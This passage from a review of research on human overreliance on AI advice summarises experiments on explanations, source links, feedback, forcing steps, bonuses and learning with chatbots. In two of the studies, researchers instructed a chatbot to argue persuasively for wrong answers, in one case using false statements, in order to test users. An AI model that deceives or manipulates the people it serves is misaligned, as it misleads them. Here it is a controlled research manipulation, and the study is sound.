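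A warning about a specific weakness gives people more information they can act on. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Telling the parent with the fever medicine that the chatbot often confuses the two strengths would be one such warning. The review calls these warnings promising, but the evidence for them is still limited.

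## Experiments on explanations, sources and feedback

A confidence label doesn't show what might be wrong with an answer, so users have to trust that the doubt is justified. An explanation, a link to a source or feedback on whether earlier answers were right could give them evidence to judge for themselves. Many designers hope explanations will help because they expect users to notice when the reasons for an answer don't make sense.

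### Explanations that win agreement

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw an AI's advice with explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would also have raised their scores, and the AI alone would have scored higher still.

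They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions from the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

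On all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and law questions), people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't measurably improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind the answer. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations didn't have this effect on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

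In one version, a researcher wrote better explanations by hand, and people also saw the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made them agree less often with doubtful answers, but their final answers were no more accurate. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, so user satisfaction was a poor measure of whether the explanations improved accuracy.

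### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people skip an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, with 80% accuracy. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

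In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the path reduced overreliance, because solving such a maze is slow but following a line is quick. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

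Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds and fixes the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, that each error costs the user an hour, and that checking always works. A check then saves six minutes on average, so it is worth two minutes but not ten. If the AI improves until one answer in a hundred is wrong, a check saves only 36 seconds, and even the two-minute check no longer pays.

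This reconciles the two sets of results. Judging an argument about a law school question takes about as much thought as answering the question. The rest of a beer review may support a different answer from the highlighted words, so people still have to read it. In both cases, the explanation made the answer look better supported without making it much easier to check. In a large maze, the explanation let people check the answer at a glance.

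The account also shows how sensible users can go wrong. They have to guess p, and someone else may bear L. For example, an applicant may lose a benefit because a clerk accepted a faulty recommendation.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI. Only three of the other 24 showed such an advantage, and in those three the pair already had it when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results had been published, and how far an explanation allows checking is a matter of degree. For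 some tasks, no explanation can make the answer verifiable. For example, a judge who reads why a program expects a defendant to reoffend still can't verify that the defendant will.

The mazes were also an unusually favourable test, because every wrong path visibly crossed a wall. A chatbot can give a smooth explanation for a wrong answer without any such visible sign of the error. In the fever medicine example, the parent could check little in a paragraph on how body weight determines the dose, but could confirm a note such as "This assumes the weaker bottle" in a few seconds.

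### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of adding explanations and links to chatbot answers. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Most people in a pilot had answered each one incorrectly. For each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional chatbot. Half of these answers were wrong, and participants did not learn the correct answers during the experiment. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both.

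The last two columns below are calculated here from the published rates. The final column is based on the assumption that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy, chatbot 50% right | People's accuracy, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
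| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers, and their effect differed significantly between right and wrong answers. The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. When it is wrong half the time, links alone do slightly better than links with an explanation. When it is right 90% of the time, people benefit from agreeing more readily, so the explanation is worth including even though it also makes them agree more with wrong answers.

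Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not open any. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and even they were usually wrong. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Dead or irrelevant links could do harm, because simply having links made people more confident in their answers, including when the chatbot had misled them.

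Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradicting answers 70% of the time and with the other wrong answers that came with explanations 83% of the time. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so something else about those questions may explain the difference. Even so, most people accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have refuted. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, which would make them easier to check.

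People may also look for the wrong things in an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and then gave a final answer. An explanation that showed a good grasp of the question was a strong sign that the AI was right, but the teams' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Reliance on specific evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked high both as a sign of a right answer and as a predictor of the teams' choices. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally.

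### Five conversations with a good or bad assistant

Whether an AI's answer is worth checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, and users can learn that only by finding out whether its earlier answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much this feedback matters.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment) instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false statements if necessary. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every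 time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. It sided with the participant in two of these conversations and against them in two, so participants could not judge its accuracy by whether it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how often people ended the fifth conversation on the AI's answer, depending on its record in the first four.

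| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Fifth question | AI always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | One they had right and were sure about | 67% | not tested | 21% |
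| 3 | No | One they had right and were sure about | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (online adults) | Yes | One they were sure about | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Experiment 3 is the strongest test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The table omits the half of its participants who saw only a bare hint. With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that a bad assistant persuades better than a good one.

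In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, the assistant always argued against a right answer that participants had been 95% sure of on average. The 67% therefore means that two-thirds of the people who had learned that their assistant was reliable gave up a right answer when it disagreed. Trusting it was reasonable, since it had been right in all four earlier conversations. In Guo and colleagues' terms, feedback helped people decide how often to follow the AI but not which answers to reject, so a user with well-calibrated trust can still accept a reliable system's rare mistake.

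Feedback mainly lowered trust. In Experiment 4, people adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first conversations where they disagreed with it, before it had any track record. A bad record didn't remove the AI's influence. In Experiment 1, people who had just seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still took its answer 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

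Participants without feedback could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. But their doubts about bad arguments didn't make them distrust the assistant in later conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. The instructions had warned everyone that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically.

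The hints in Experiment 3 named an answer without arguing for it. They changed fewer minds than conversation did (17% against 42%), and without feedback they were no more persuasive when true than when false. Discussion therefore made the AI more convincing, but it also gave people who knew something about the question a claim they could test. True claims lost their advantage over false ones on questions where people had little confidence, which are presumably the ones people most often take to a chatbot.

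### Human advisors and the limits of the evidence

In Experiment 4, other participants replaced some of the AI advisors and also had to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the person and the advisor agreed from the start.

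A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. In the fifth conversation, human advisors who had always been right persuaded 51% of people, and those who had been right half the time persuaded 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the human advisors knew little about the questions, so a poor explanation may have cancelled out the credit for a right answer. The advisors were untrained strangers, and a doctor or teacher who knew the subject might do much better.

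The questions were puzzles, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants had nothing at stake and earned no money for correct answers. Only students took part in the versions without feedback. The assistant's errors were deliberate, and unintended ones may be easier or harder to spot.

Five conversations in one sitting are very few, although the extreme records made the lesson easy to learn. Most users would see no errors in five conversations with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). They would need feedback on many more answers to tell it from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time.

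The quiz tournament suggests that people can make finer distinctions with practice. When the two AI answers conflicted, the share of cases in which teams chose the right one rose over the rounds from 27% to 75%. The players were experts in a familiar setting, and they soon found out whether an answer was right. The question themes also changed between rounds, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

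### Tasks with feedback, and substitutes for it

Some everyday uses of AI give quick feedback, such as when code fails to run or a formula gives a total that doesn't match the receipts. But this feedback reveals only some errors, since code that runs can still contain a security hole.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on many other kinds of advice is poor. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive too late for anyone to learn from them. A job application can be rejected for many reasons besides the chatbot's edits. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never get a decisive answer.

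Gor and colleagues recommend showing users a running record of where an AI has succeeded and failed, broken down by subject. A single overall score would encourage the same broad trust that misled people in Experiment 3. Keeping such a record requires someone to establish which answers were right. A hospital could compare an AI's suggestions with later test results, but the maker of a general chatbot seldom learns the outcome. Users' approval can't replace that check, because 89% of people in Experiment 2 ended up agreeing with an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, and they would probably have given it a thumbs-up.

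An employer could also mix cases with known answers into the normal work, much as Lyell and colleagues planted errors in their experiment, and tell staff afterwards how they and the AI did. Quick feedback on these cases could teach people where the AI tends to fail, even when the outcomes of real cases take months to arrive. The experiments on feedback make this approach promising, but none of them tried it in a workplace.

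A second AI's opinion is easier to get, but people can misuse it. In the quiz tournament, when one of the two AIs repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Teams took the agreement as confirmation, although the matching answer was only another guess.

Designers can make each answer easier to check even when no feedback will come. They can link directly to the sentence that supports a claim and show the assumption the answer depends on.

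## Experiments on interfaces that make people think first

Making an answer easy to check helps only if people stop to check it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people rarely admit ignorance once an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people each received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

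The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. In the first experiment, participants could send it each question live. In the others, they saw one of three wrong answers saved for that question.

News reports such as Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) combine figures from different groups. In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. The share of right answers across the later experiments was 27% without AI and 9% with it among people whose pay didn't depend on accuracy. Only one experiment measured confidence, which was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People with AI answered more questions but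 got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given without it.

The last two experiments tested whether money would restore people's caution. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder of these terms at every question.

| How the AI's answer appeared | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
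|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped only a little. Based on these averages, paid participants who could request the AI's answer would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI. Participants who declined every question would have lost nothing.

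The participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so trusting it was not necessarily unreasonable. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, a case Marcoccia and colleagues did not test, the drop in "I don't know" answers would have been mostly a gain.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own judgement, with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating a defined task, as people do with a calculator.

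The experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot argue for the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and for the tempting wrong answer on the others.

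People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles where it was accurate and 32% where it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much they relied on the chatbot, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot caused mistakes.

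In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% among people without pay or feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even so, they got only 46% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle they attempted without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

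### Three ways to delay the advice

Cognitive forcing is a step in an interface that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis can interrupt a hasty judgement. AI designers have mainly tried three versions:

- Answer first: the user commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and can change their mind. A disagreement gives them a reason to look again.
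- Ask for it: the AI's answer stays hidden until the user clicks a button. A user who already has an answer may not need to click.
- Wait for it: the AI's answer appears after a delay, which gives the user time to form a view.

The film experiments suggest that requiring people to press a button does little to keep them from consulting the AI. Unpaid participants who had to request the AI's answer did so for more than five of the six questions, and they declined about as rarely as people who saw it automatically.

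Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three steps in *To Trust or to Think*, and most later work builds on their experiment. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. On a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate, such as a portion of rice, and suggested replacing something else.

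Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The rest had one of the three forcing steps, and the waiting version had a 30-second delay. Each person tried two designs.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
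| AI wrong: picked the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removal and replacement both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: removal and replacement both right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when they chose which ingredient to remove. For the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people who were made to think first still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice.

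Forcing made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but hardly changed their accuracy over all the meals, so it must have made them less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases accuracy on the choice of ingredient fell by roughly five percentage points. As with explanations and links, whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three steps, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose.

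The experiment also provides mixed evidence for a finding it is known for, that people dislike the designs that help them. People rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, but did not like them significantly less (3.62 out of 5 on average, against 3.78) or trust them significantly less (3.72 against 3.91). However, individuals who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

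Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, and from 3% to 6% among people who scored low. Only the first increase was statistically significant. On the choice of ingredient, the gains were much closer, at 21 and 17 points, and both were significant. Whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking depends on the measure used.

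### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside a long piece of work, so users have to judge a whole approach instead of a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on such plans with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

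One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the fault.

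People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults, and people who answered the "what if" question missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". Doing both exercises had no clear benefit. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason not to judge these designs by user ratings.

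However, a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, as published, associates the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback than no exercise. It also reverses the raw finding that people judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this analysis. If so, it would favour the assumptions exercise. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise works better than a plain button.

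Still, the assumptions exercise might work better because it gives people claims they can check. For example, they can compare "The AI assumed that all the reviews came from current customers" with the reviews. Imagining what would happen if a step failed also takes effort, but it doesn't direct anyone to a particular fault.

### Paying people to think

Forcing steps try to change how people think about an answer, but the maze experiments suggested that people sometimes accept bad advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational person would do so. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right and *h* the person's own chance. A right answer earns *r*, a wrong one loses *L*, and working out the answer costs effort *c*. The person should accept the AI's answer whenever

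a ≥ h − c/(r + L).

Suppose a right answer earns 5 points (r), a wrong one loses 5 (L), and the effort of working it out is worth 1 point (c). Then c/(r + L) is 0.1, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept advice from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. A better uncertainty display wouldn't change the decision, because this person already understands the AI perfectly.

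An employer who wants the more accurate answer could add a bonus *b* for solving a case correctly without the AI. The condition then becomes

a ≥ h + (b × h − c)/(r + L),

and the bias towards the AI disappears when b = c/h. In the example, that is 1/0.8, or 1.25 points.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for solving cases without the AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p for solving the case themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p available only when the AI's confidence was low.

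| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve the case, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but some of that change was only on paper. Several participants said that they chose "solve" to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. (Others who gave the AI's answer may have reached it independently.)

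The targeted bonus seems to have worked better than the flat one, especially on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% without a bonus. The paper reports even the small overall differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to accept because they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, with only 60 people in each group. The weighting in the analysis probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

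The targeted bonus also increased mental load, and people who had it completed fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives them roughly 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus. An employer who cares about correct decisions per hour could reasonably reject the targeted bonus.

### Designs that withhold a verdict

All these interfaces eventually show an answer for the user to accept or reject. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user would name the options they are considering and the system would give evidence for and against each one, without recommending any. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what in the scan supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then do the same for heart failure. This leaves the user to weigh the evidence and decide, but it requires someone who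 can think of plausible options.

Two of the experiments on explanations and advice came close to this idea, and neither is encouraging. When Bansal and colleagues added arguments for the opposite answer, people agreed less with doubtful advice but were no more accurate. When Bo and colleagues gave reasons without stating the answer, people rejected more of both the good and the bad advice. Neither is a full test, because Bansal and colleagues still showed the AI's choice, and Bo and colleagues gave reasons for only one answer. Some tutoring programs also withhold the answer, giving hints instead to help students learn.

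An AI can also ask the user questions before it answers. The fever medicine chatbot, for example, should ask which bottle the parent has. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such clarifying questions can make people less careful afterwards.

In one experiment, 180 people each used an AI assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. In two of the three decisions, the assistant's reply broke one of the stated requirements. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that matched that preference but could not be installed in time.

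People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the replies, asked for fewer changes and accepted more replies unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if a question had covered that part of the decision. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

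There is still reason to ask which bottle the parent has. A good clarifying question should prevent some mistakes, which this study couldn't measure because the researchers fixed the number of mistakes. The result does show that a question meant to inform the AI differs from one meant to make the user think. Zheng and colleagues cite other research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims.

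Writing has no single right answer to withhold, so designers have tried showing people how much they borrow from the AI. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with AI suggestions for some of the tasks. Those who saw a fully written answer produced text that was closer to the AI's in wording and tone. They then built an editor that measures this similarity as the person writes. Four students tried it, and their comments suggest that it made them more aware of what they were reusing. With so few people and no comparison group, it is too early to say whether the editor changes how anyone writes. High similarity isn't always a fault, since a writer may have considered the AI's sentence and agreed with it.

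### Objections to friction

Designers call steps that deliberately slow people down "friction". One objection is that friction is paternalistic, because someone who asks for earbud recommendations wants recommendations, and respect for human agency should include the choice to delegate. Letting users turn the step off would answer this objection but, like the adjustable defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec, would give the least protection to the people most eager to rely on the AI. The objection is much weaker when a mistake would harm someone else. A clerk who decides benefit claims has no right to skip the thinking that an applicant depends on, so an employer can fairly require the clerk to record a judgement before seeing the AI's.

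Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only where they are likely to improve the decision, as the targeted bonus was meant to do. That depends on a good uncertainty signal. In the earlier example, where a chatbot's interface flags 34 of 100 answers, a wait before only the flagged answers would add 17 minutes, but nine of the 25 wrong answers would appear without a wait.

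People may also get used to friction and respond without thinking, as they can with repeated approval prompts. The experiments above can't rule this out because each took place in a single sitting, usually under an hour. The participants who collected a bonus for "solving" photographs they had not solved learned to do so in only five minutes. A designer might slow the decline in attention by using forcing steps rarely and asking for something people can't supply without looking, such as the strength printed on a label. It is unknown whether that would still work after six months.

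The last objection is that forcing steps mainly help the people who need them least. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking were already more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. If forcing steps mainly benefit the first group, they widen the gap. The meal experiment supports this worry on only one of its two measures. People who scored low on need for cognition also didn't like or trust the system any less with a forcing step, whereas high scorers did. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter steps might suit people who are less inclined to think hard, though designers would first have to identify them.

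## Studies of what people can do once the AI is taken away

Experiments on forcing steps measure how well people make decisions with an AI's help. To find out whether people can still reason alone, researchers have to take the AI away. In the simplest design, they randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Any difference in scores beyond chance comes from how people practised.

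Scores during practice with an AI are a poor guide to what people can do without it. A pupil who copies a chatbot's correct answer gets full marks and may learn nothing. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning, which is what someone can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that companies' usage records cover very many people but can't show what those people could do without the tool, while experiments can show this only on a small scale.

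Most of these experiments study learners and test whether AI keeps them from acquiring a skill. Deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has, is harder to study because it may take months or years.

### Turkish pupils with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.) In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

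The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, now an old model. The rest had a tutor that used the same model with extra hidden instructions, which included the solution to each problem, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

In the table, the scores for the two AI groups add the estimated effect of each tool to the average for pupils without AI.

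| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a gap of five points out of 100, or about a fifth of the standard deviation. The tutor group did about as well as pupils without AI, despite much higher practice scores. Both tools narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger pupils during practice, but not on the exam.

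Bastani and colleagues conclude that the plain chatbot harmed pupils mainly because they used it as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have worked out. It could also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" But on problems where it tended to make logical errors, pupils' practice scores fell sharply, with no clear further drop on the matching exam questions. If Bastani and colleagues are right, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't help, and pupils might rely on it even more.

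Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. The exam also came straight after practice, so the gap might have shrunk or grown by the end of term.

Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Workers' reports that they think less when using AI are therefore a poor substitute for a test.

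### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 working programmers $150 each to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Half the programmers had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. After at most 35 minutes of coding, everyone took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

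The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

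The gap was widest on the debugging questions. While coding, the typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by having to fix these errors themselves. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so to learn, people have to put their effort into understanding the code.

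The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
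| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| No AI | 26 | 23 min | 67% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI, in about the same time. People who had the AI write all the code finished three and a half minutes sooner but scored 28 points lower. The 86% figure comes from only two people, too few to base advice on. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts might have done well anyway. To test the advice, researchers would have to assign people to each way of working at random.

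Unlike the Turkish pupils, programmers with AI rated their learning lower than those without it, and some wrote that they had been lazy. They had little reason to make more effort, since the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible and nobody needed Trio for their job. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for years might have used the same assistant more carefully. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which leave people less to do, to reduce learning further, though their experiment didn't include one.

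It is hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first two pilot studies, about 35% and then 25% of that group used it anyway, even after a stricter warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks may well understate AI's effect on learning.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

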